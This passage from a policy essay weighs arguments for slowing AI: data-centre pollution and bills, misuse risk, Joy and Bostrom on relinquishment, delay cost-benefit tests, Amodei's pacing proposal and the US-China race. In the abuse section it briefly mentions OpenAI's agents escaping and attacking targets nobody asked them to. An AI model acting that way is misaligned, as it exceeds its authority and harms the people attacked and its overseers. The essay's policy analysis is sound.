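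Engineers already know how to prevent most of this. Some of the turbines have a catalytic filter, and those produced about 22% of the fleet's electricity but only 2% of its nitrogen oxides. Over 30 years, a filter on a new turbine would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost. But during a single "temporary" installation it would prevent less damage than it costs, and over 80% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, so neither the company nor the state has much reason to insist on one.

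Most data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts and run them regularly to test them. According to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025), testing ten large generators emits about 12 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. The Southaven turbines emit about 1,900 tonnes. So diesel testing is a much smaller problem at any one site, although big sites have many more than ten generators, and some are close to houses.

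There is much less evidence on noise. National totals don't help, because whether a data center's cooling fans disturb someone's sleep depends on how far they are from the bedroom and what stands in between. Noise is therefore a reasonable basis for rules about distance and sound levels, but a poor one for national policy.

Farmland has become a bigger issue because developers are moving to the countryside. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a finding that 87% of existing American data centres are in urban areas but more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a proposed site in Utah that would cover about 40,000 acres, an enormous area for one county. Nationally, though, data centres would take up only a small share of farmland. *Mapping the environmental costs of U.S. data centers*, from the Santa Barbara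 research group emLab, gives a projection of 65 new data centres a month from 2026 to 2030, or 3,900 in all. Even if each took 1,000 acres of farmland, which is surely an overestimate, together they would use less than half a percent of the roughly 880 million acres that Americans farm. That would not threaten the food supply, but farmers who rent their fields can still lose them when the landlord sells.

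### Household bills

A data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. For example, a grid that sells 10 TWh a year and spends $1 billion a year on its plants and wires has a cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the data centre in the leakage example buys another 7 TWh a year and the grid has capacity to spare, the same $1 billion is spread over 17 TWh, and the cost per kilowatt-hour falls to about 6 cents. If the utility instead has to spend an extra $1.2 billion a year on new plants and lines, and all customers share the expense, the cost per kilowatt-hour rises to about 13 cents. If the data centre then buys only half the electricity it promised to, that rises to about 16 cents.

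Real cases are more complicated, but the IEA's analysis follows the same logic. It finds that growing demand can lower prices where there is excess supply and raise them where supply is tight. It also finds that data centres are especially likely to require new investment because they are large and are built quickly. Developers also tend to request larger grid connections than they need at first. Regulators can protect households by making data centres pay for the equipment built to serve them. Some technology companies, including Microsoft, have pledged not to pass on such costs, but Understanding AI notes that many voters don't believe them.

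It is hard to tell how much of a recent increase in energy bills is due to AI, since a bill doesn't separate the effect of data centres from that of other causes, such as the war between the United States and Iran. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, think the war has had the most visible effect on energy prices.

### Clean power, efficiency and climate benefits

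The industry's first defence is that it buys clean power. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and data-centre operators have conditional deals for 45 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors. The renewable contracts help wind and solar developers raise money, but the nuclear deals supply no electricity unless the reactors are built.

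Contracts for clean electricity can also make a company's reported emissions lower than those from the power it uses. Google reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a prompt that takes 0.24 watt-hours. That is about 0.125 kg per kilowatt-hour, roughly a third of the rate on the cleaner grid in the leakage example. Mytton explains that the figure is "market-based", meaning Google counts the clean electricity it has contracted to buy. If a solar farm stops producing at sunset, the servers still draw whatever the local grid supplies.

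Although the industry advertises its clean power, developers are planning a lot of new gas capacity. Qiang and colleagues cite a count of 189 gigawatts of American gas capacity in development to power data centres directly, nearly double the total at the start of 2026. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, though even 15 gigawatts is a lot. Proposed projects are often never built. Britain's 140 proposed data centres would need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

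Efficiency is a better defence, though only a partial one. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* reports that the energy used by a median text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in 12 months. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has been falling by a factor of at least ten each year. It also calculates that answering every internet search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity.

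But people are giving AI much bigger tasks. Bahi (2026) compiled 134 published estimates of AI energy use in *TokWatt* and arrived at 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, 4.7 for an answer from a model that reasons at length first, and 150 for a task handed to a coding agent. The chat figure is fairly solid, since five independent estimates agree to within a factor of two, but the reasoning figure comes almost entirely from one modelling study.

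Bahi also notes that a billion people who each use 24 watt-hours a day draw one gigawatt on average. Ten short chat answers per person per day would take about a seventh of a gigawatt, while one coding task per person per day would take more than six gigawatts. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather checked the history of his own AI agent and found that his median prompt used about 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query, enough to cancel nearly two years of efficiency gains at Google's rate. (Fast Company Middle East printed his figure of 150 watt-hours as kilowatt-hours, overstating it a thousandfold.) This energy isn't necessarily wasted, since an agent's task may well replace hours of somebody's work, but total energy use may not fall even if energy per task does.

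The most ambitious defence is that AI will help the climate more than it harms it. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy use, if companies and governments remove the barriers to adopting them. That is nearly four times as much energy as data centres will use in 2030. However, the IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4%, which might cancel the whole saving.

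Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign group, reviewed prominent claims about AI's climate benefits and found that most concern "traditional" AI, which uses far less energy than consumer chatbots and image generators. A grid operator can use software to predict faults without anyone building a larger chatbot, so the software's benefits don't justify the chatbot's emissions. MIT Sloan (2026) argues that AI's emissions are happening now, while the innovations that might make up for them are speculative and would arrive too late to undo the warming in between. Frontier AI could still produce a breakthrough, but the 13-exajoule figure is not evidence that it will.

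### Cleaner data centres or less AI

Many environmental organisations want the industry to do less harm to the environment. The American Lung Association (2026) wants data centres to run on clean electricity and to replace diesel backup with clean power and storage. The Pacific Institute wants companies to consider water when choosing sites and to publish their water figures. The technology think tank ITIF opposes federal mandates on water but supports much of this. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) recommends that states require each facility to disclose its water use, and that they review large projects' effects on the local watershed.

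If these arguments succeed, they justify conditions on building, such as requiring filters on turbines, limiting water use on peak days, or rejecting the worst sites. A local moratorium could make sense while officials write the rules. But the arguments would not limit how much AI a company could build once it met every condition.

Other environmentalists think there should be less AI. Their best argument is that clean power is scarce. Wind power used to run AI can't also replace coal power, and Smith and colleagues' central estimate implies that data centres will cause about a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. If that argument is right, it would justify limiting how much electricity AI can use until grids are much cleaner, even if every data centre had a contract for wind power.

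But electric cars and air conditioners also use scarce clean power. Singling out AI requires believing that it is worth less than they are, which carbon measurements cannot show. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will accept water use that someone who thinks chatbots are useless will resent.

Schneier and Sanders, who are critical of the AI companies, think it is a mistake to single out data centres on environmental grounds. Heating buildings causes about 10% of the world's carbon emissions, they write, and heat pumps on renewable power could cut that fivefold. That doesn't excuse the emissions from data centres, but it matters if campaigners have limited time. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax AI computation, and MIT Sloan favours a meaningful carbon price. Either would make people pay for more of the damage and let them decide whether a task was worth it. A carbon price would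 also treat AI like every other use of energy, and if it applied nationally, a developer couldn't avoid it by moving to another state.

The environmental case gives very little support to a ban on superintelligence in particular, because companies could use just as much electricity running today's models for more people. A cap on AI's electricity use would probably slow frontier development somewhat, but a company could meet it by generating fewer videos while it continued to train its next model.

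## Slowing AI because it could be abused

A data centre could run on clean power, keep its neighbours' bills low and disturb nobody, and still train a model that helps someone build a weapon. People who want to slow AI because they fear abuse care about what a model can do and who can get hold of it. Their argument goes like this:

1. Some uses of advanced AI would kill enormous numbers of people or help a tyranny last indefinitely.
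2. The more people who can use such AI, the more likely it is that someone will attempt one of these things.
3. Safeguards take time to build and test, and AI's capabilities are growing faster.
4. So developers should hold capabilities back until the safeguards are ready.

The second step is that the risk of abuse grows with the number of users. Suppose one person in a hundred million would start a plague if an AI could talk them through it. The chance that a thousand users include such a person is about 1 in 100,000, but a billion users would include about ten. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely right, but a few among a billion users could be enough. A better objection is that a would-be mass murderer also needs equipment, materials and patience, which a chatbot can't supply,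 so most attempts would probably fail.

Anthropic's experience is good evidence for the third step. In the autumn of 2026, the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, weren't good enough. Dario Amodei admitted that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Laws take even longer to develop, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

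The conclusion is still vague, because "ready" could mean almost anything. No safeguard is perfect, so demanding certainty would amount to a permanent ban.

### Criminals, states and companies

Criminals and terrorists mostly depend on models that other people have built, so a developer can hinder them by training its model to refuse harmful requests and by watching for suspicious accounts and closing them. This stops working if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

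AI companies disagree about how much the risk of abuse matters. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a public letter from the summer of 2026 that defended open models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it. Three days later, Amodei warned about cyberattacks and biological attacks but added that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

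A government can build its own model or pressure a company that has one, and a developer's safeguards do little to stop a customer who can have them removed. After Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, TechRadar reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A tyrant also may not need a better model than today's, since reading everybody's messages requires sustained effort more than high intelligence. Slowing frontier AI development helps much less against this kind of abuse than courts and elections do.

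The companies could abuse AI too. A developer could make a popular chatbot describe one candidate slightly more favourably than another, or secretly use an unreleased model to outmanoeuvre its competitors and regulators. Delaying a public release doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because the company has sole use of the model for longer. If more capable models should be held back until safeguards are ready, companies should also have to delay using them internally.

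In all these cases a person intends the harm, which distinguishes abuse from misalignment. Amodei counts the escape of OpenAI's agents as misalignment because they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The same attacks would have been abuse if a criminal had ordered them, although the hacked companies might not have noticed the difference.

The distinction between abuse and misalignment matters because safeguards against one may not work against the other. A classifier that detects a criminal's request will miss a model that goes wrong during an innocent task, and a perfectly obedient model would be ideal for a criminal. Someone who thinks engineers will soon solve misalignment therefore still has reason, and possibly more reason, to worry about abuse.

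### Relinquishment and its price

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the classic case for holding back technology in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, so individuals and small groups could cause destruction that had once taken a state. He also thought the products might copy themselves, so that an engineered germ, unlike a bomb, could keep spreading after its release.

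Joy considered building shields against each technology and decided that the shields would be about as dangerous as the threats. An artificial immune system for the planet, for example, might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He concluded that the only realistic option was "relinquishment", which meant not developing technologies that are too dangerous and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

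Joy's main precedent was America's decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The reasoning was that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. Similarly, a frontier model costs a fortune to train and almost nothing to copy. The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept a huge programme. Joy also admitted that his three technologies would be harder to police, because businesses want them and their commercial uses are hard to separate from their military ones. Checking that people had stopped would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, and many would resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

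Joy's alarm began with a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who replied to him in *Promise and Peril* (2000). Kurzweil argued that these developments were inevitable and that people should manage them with ethical guidelines and oversight. He gave the example of computer viruses, which programmers had contained well enough that nobody proposed giving up the internet. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that relinquishing technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to enhance humans, criticised the idea more harshly in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become a "frightening dystopia" if anybody tried to enforce it.

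But Kurzweil accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment: giving up particular dangerous things, such as tiny machines that can copy themselves in the wild, while keeping the rest of the field. This makes his disagreement with Joy smaller than it looks, since Joy didn't want to give up everything either. It also weakens the claim that technology is inevitable. If people can agree not to build one kind of machine, at least some technology isn't inevitable, and the argument is then about how much they can give up and who would check.

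In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if only checking could save us. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good for us and some have been mixed, but the urn may also hold a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. In one thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. It is hard to see how cities could survive that, however rare murderous people are. Nuclear bombs turned out to be difficult to make, but Bostrom points out that we had no guarantee of this beforehand.

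Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, the world can't reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people have widely varying motives. He doesn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true. If it is, he writes, stability would require "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". He imagines an extreme version of such policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings for signs that somebody is building a weapon.

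Using AI surveillance to protect people from criminals would give governments the best tool for tyranny that anyone has ever had. A person could sensibly prefer a small risk of catastrophe.

This trade-off also gives people who dislike surveillance a reason to slow AI. Today only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they need enormous buildings full of specialized chips. An inspector can watch those companies without looking into anybody's home. If training becomes cheap enough for a small group to do it in a basement, effective inspection will have to be much more intrusive. Limits at the frontier may therefore be a way to avoid Bostrom's cameras, but only until cheaper methods catch up.

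### Attack and defence in 2026

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use to break in) were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and finds that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

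Researchers usually record a flaw so that somebody will fix it, so a surge in recorded flaws is partly a sign that defenders are busy. But if the total doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. If attackers exploited 1.4% in both years, they used about 1,400 flaws in 2026 and fewer than 700 in 2025. They may also exploit some of the newest flaws later.

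Finding software flaws takes much the same skill as exploiting them. Axios reports that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit flaws that nobody had noticed in nearly two decades. Defenders can search their own software first, but somebody then has to write, test and install each repair. So far AI has not enabled attackers to overwhelm defenders, but it has left a very long list of repairs to make. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a VulnCheck review of the flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The review counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers.

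Evidence about propaganda is also mixed. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI banned in October. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

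In both cases, AI made an old kind of deception easier to carry out, but people could still resist it. However, OpenAI could only catch people who used its own service, and a careful operator would run an open model on a private computer.

No count comparable to VulnCheck's exists for surveillance or military uses, because governments seldom disclose whom they watch. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that at least one government wanted fewer limits than a developer would accept, but it doesn't show how often officials abuse the tools they already have.

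None of this is much evidence about rare disasters. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and nobody is known to have killed thousands of people with AI's help since. But if the chance of that happening were 1% a year, there would be a 96% chance of four years passing without it. Even if the chance were 50% a year, there would still be about a 6% chance. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's, so the early years are hardly evidence about the next ones.

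Success in software security may not carry over to biology either. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and make, and people then have to agree to take it. Computer viruses also rarely kill anyone, which is the main reason Kurzweil's comparison with them was reassuring.

### When a delay is worth it

Since nobody can count disasters that haven't happened, people who argue about slowing AI have to compare a guess about risk with a guess about benefits. A simple test makes the comparison clearer. A delay of *d* years is worth it if:

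fall in the probability of disaster × loss from the disaster > *d* × yearly benefit forgone

The gains and losses from delaying AI can both be measured in years of benefit. Suppose the disaster would be as bad as losing 1,000 years of what AI would bring. If a one-year delay lowers the disaster's probability by one percentage point, it gains 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 years of benefit, and loses one, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the delay lowers the probability by only 0.05 percentage points, it gains 0.0005 × 1,000, or half a year, and still loses one, so it is better not to wait.

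If the loss is worth 1,000 years, a year of delay is justified only if it reduces the probability of that loss by at least 0.1 percentage points. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,000-year figure. Someone thinking of human extinction may want a far larger one. At 10,000 years, even a fall of 0.05 points would justify a one-year delay, because it would save an expected 5 years. For a terrible attack from which the world recovers, 100 years may be closer, and then a one-point fall only breaks even.

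The delay also has to lower the probability overall. If a careful developer waits and a careless one takes the lead, the delay could raise the risk, and it would then be unjustified however large the possible loss. A year of waiting also achieves nothing unless people use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because people could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two, spent on making models do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

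That claim is mainly about misalignment. To reduce abuse, people would have to use the time for other work, such as training better classifiers, repairing many software flaws, and protecting model weights from theft. Some of these tasks take a roughly fixed amount of time. If a classifier needs three months of work, a two-week delay may barely help, and a year's delay may help little more than a three-month one.

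Nobody knows whether a year's delay would lower the probability of disaster by a full percentage point or a twentieth of one, and what we should do depends on the answer. The test can't provide that figure, but it does show that someone can think disaster very unlikely and still favour a delay, or take disaster seriously and oppose a particular delay because they think it wouldn't help.

### When only one country waits

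A delay by one country may well not help enough, because an attacker can choose among all the world's models and will use the least protected one that is good enough. Suppose that a one-year delay everywhere would lower the probability of disaster by one percentage point. If only the United States waited, and 19 out of 20 potential attackers could get what they wanted from a foreign model, the probability would fall by just 0.05 points. On the figures above, only the worldwide delay passes the test.

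Ordinary users would also lose somewhat less from a slowdown, since they could switch to a foreign model. But hospitals and banks have legal and practical reasons not to switch that hardly apply to terrorists.

How much one country can achieve by slowing down alone depends on its lead. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. While the lead over China lasts, attackers couldn't get an equally capable model elsewhere, so a short American delay could have close to its full effect. Once the lead is gone, further delay achieves much less, and the country can't use the same lead again for the next model.

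In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that a lead of this size is nowhere near enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, and so probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Under this plan, if the talks failed, American developers would resume and go as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland is mostly concerned with keeping control of superintelligence, but abuse raises the same problem when attackers can choose their supplier.

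The effect of a national delay also depends on how people use the time. If American developers spent six months improving their own models' refusals, only American models would become safer. Repairing software that everyone uses would also protect against attackers with Chinese models, so it would help even if no other country slowed down.

### Remedies short of a halt

Many ways of reducing abuse give up only a small part of AI's benefits, which makes them much easier to justify. Limits on particular uses often give up the least. If a law stopped governments from using AI to track citizens without a warrant, scientists and accountants could still use AI as before. Criminals would ignore limits like this, so they are best suited to governments and companies, which have to answer to courts. A limit that one AI company writes into its contracts is weaker, because the customer can go to a competitor.

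Staged release means giving a new model to a few vetted users before everyone else, and widening access as evidence about it comes in. It directly addresses the worry about a billion users. Suppose that holding back a model forgoes a tenth of a year's benefit and lowers the probability of disaster by 0.05 percentage points. If a disaster would lose 1,000 years' worth of benefit, the delay saves an expected 0.5 years' worth and loses 0.1. The same reduction in risk was too small to justify a year's halt, but it easily justifies this delay. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the vetted users, and a company or government that chose its friends would gain a good deal of power over everyone else.

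Staged release puts defence first if the vetted users maintain important software, because they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. This comes closest to what Kurzweil wanted, and it works best where repairs are quick. The backlog in Anthropic's list suggests that many software projects now need people to install repairs more urgently than another model to find flaws.

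These measures all depend on safeguards roughly keeping up with models. If models improve so fast that each is obsolete before testing is finished, a developer can stage every release perfectly and still fall further behind on safeguards. That is the main argument for pacing, which means slowing the development of all frontier models.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on July 28, had 1,134 signers at launch, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number later reached 1,386. All the signers work at companies that build frontier AI, including smaller ones such as Thinking Machines.

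The signers mainly fear that AI will soon automate AI research, and that capabilities will then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Their first concern was therefore misalignment, but they also want the option to buy time for security measures and oversight, which would help against abuse. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together, so they want Washington to help develop them.

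This request is modest and fits the problem of one country waiting alone, though it is easy to mock people who ask the government to help them stop doing something they do every day. A verifiable agreement might turn a fall of 0.05 points into a fall of one point, and the means of verification have to be developed before they are needed. In a comment on the statement's website, one signer warns that pacing works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

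Because the statement was modest, it was also easy to support. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI agreed that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", a position a company can hold for a long time without slowing down.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further in September and asked companies to slow down now. In his first essay on pacing he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development among democracies, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he followed it with an outline for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it, the law would have five parts:

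- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block a release or further training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
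- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Only some of this is aimed at abuse. Compulsory testing would help prevent the release of a model that explains how to make a weapon. Evaluators inside a company could notice its executives misusing an unreleased model, which no test at release would catch. The speed limit is mostly about keeping AI under human control. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

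Amodei also considered slowing development by limiting the computing power that companies can use for AI research. According to Johnson, he is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack safeguards, because that would give companies a reason to build safeguards sooner. Blocking seems the better way to prevent abuse, since a cap on computing power would slow careful and careless companies equally.

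Anthropic has also taken some of these steps alone. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to its next model. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. During its 14-day wait, Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security, so the wait is a small example of defence first.

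People who want AI to stop think this is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI is six generations away from escaping human control. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, less than three months. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers would keep working with older models while they waited.

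By the test above, neither wait has to reduce the risk by much to be worthwhile. With a loss worth 1,000 years, a 14-day delay to all of AI's benefits would be justified if it lowered the probability of disaster by 0.004 percentage points, and a 90-day delay would need to lower it by about 0.025. The actual thresholds are lower, because customers could go on using the models during the wait. The main concern is that two weeks may be too short to learn anything that changes what a developer does next.

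Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and partly because he thinks developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That is a little unfair, since the heads of several competing companies supported his call in September.

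The plan is weakest against abuse by governments. An agency that can block a model could also hint that it would approve one faster if the developer helped with surveillance. Outside evaluators might notice, but they would need the right to tell the public, and a government that wanted such help would have a strong reason to deny them that right.

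## The case against slowing down

The test for a worthwhile delay counted each year of waiting as the loss of one year of AI's benefits. Some opponents of slowing down think we would lose much more than that, and others think a delay would mostly help China. Still others distrust the people asking for a delay, or don't think anyone should need permission to invent things.

### People who die waiting

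If people could one day settle other galaxies, any delay would mean the loss of an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) puts the loss at more than ten trillion possible lives per second. This assumes that ten billion people could live around each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of that length to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

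Bostrom added that speed matters much more to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist, because they may die before the technology arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows from that view. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will follow if nothing changes. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. So few 20-year-olds die in any given year that life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everybody at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

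(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true of any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk, because people can usually wait and make the operation safer. In his basic model, they should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work saves more people than die of ordinary causes in that year. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives no wait for a starting risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and over nine years for 50%.

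This is far stricter than the earlier test, which required a year's delay to lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. An average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year, and in Bostrom's model, someone who dies during the wait loses all 1,400 years, not just one.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks researchers would learn most about safety once they had the finished system, so he would hurry until then and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. This conflicts less with Amodei's plan than it seems, since the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would begin after a company had built a model. But Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, or exempt military projects and push the work into them. Chips and methods could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI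 advanced in a dangerous jump when the pause ended.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position a form of accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation leaves out people not yet born, and by his own reasoning in 2003, including them reverses the result. In replies to critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom defends the focus on existing people as one part of a more complicated ethics.

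The answer also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same inequality would put the limit at 33%. A heart patient also consents to surgery individually, whereas everyone would have to undergo this operation together, even though Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

The people who decide whether to deploy AGI may also be the wrong people to trust with that decision. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

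There is already some evidence of medical benefits. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025 Xu, Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a 12-week trial of a drug that researchers had designed with AI to treat a deadly lung disease. Among the 71 patients, those who took the highest once-daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

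A pause in frontier training wouldn't stop this kind of work, which uses specialised systems. In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) reports that Amodei himself thinks the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". But if most of the benefits are still to come, a delay postpones nearly all of them. If frontier AI would add one percentage point to the world's yearly economic growth, starting a year late would leave the world about 1% poorer in every later year, which is more than $1 trillion a year at today's output.

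### The race with China

"Whoever wins AI wins," President Trump said in Ireland in September 2026. He also blamed safety warnings on "negative forces" that he said bring up things that won't happen (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, had warned in January that too much pessimism could lose America the race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In August Sacks said that a federal regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that China would not accept the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*).

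If China keeps building AI regardless of what America does, an American halt won't prevent superintelligence and will only make it more likely that the Chinese government controls it. Many people who want to slow down accept this, including Amodei, who wants to keep the limits on selling advanced chips to China.

America's lead in AI is short. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers unreleased models.

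If American companies are three months ahead of Chinese ones, a 90-day halt by American companies alone would erase their lead, and a year's halt would put them nine months behind. They would lose less if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, because China would then slow down too. But such a short lead is also an argument against racing, since years of effort have put America only slightly ahead.

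Kahn replies to Sacks that some of China's AI laws, such as its rules on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than America's, and that the United States won the Cold War with strict rules on nuclear material. This is a good answer to the claim that any regulation means losing the race. It doesn't show that a country can slow down and still win, because rules about transporting plutonium didn't require America to build fewer bombs.

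A better reply is that neither country has to stop alone if each can check on the other. Bostrom describes a deal in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. Sites that big are hard to hide, and satellites could detect even the exhaust from the gas turbines at Southaven.

Inspectors could check a complete stop more easily than a slower pace, because it is hard to tell whether a busy data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Yet most companies say they want the slower pace. A country that signed an agreement could also cheat, as the Soviet Union did over biological weapons, and cheating gets easier as training gets cheaper. Verification looks practical for a short pause at the largest sites, but doubtful for a permanent ban.

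The Trump administration seems to think some cooperation with China is possible. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

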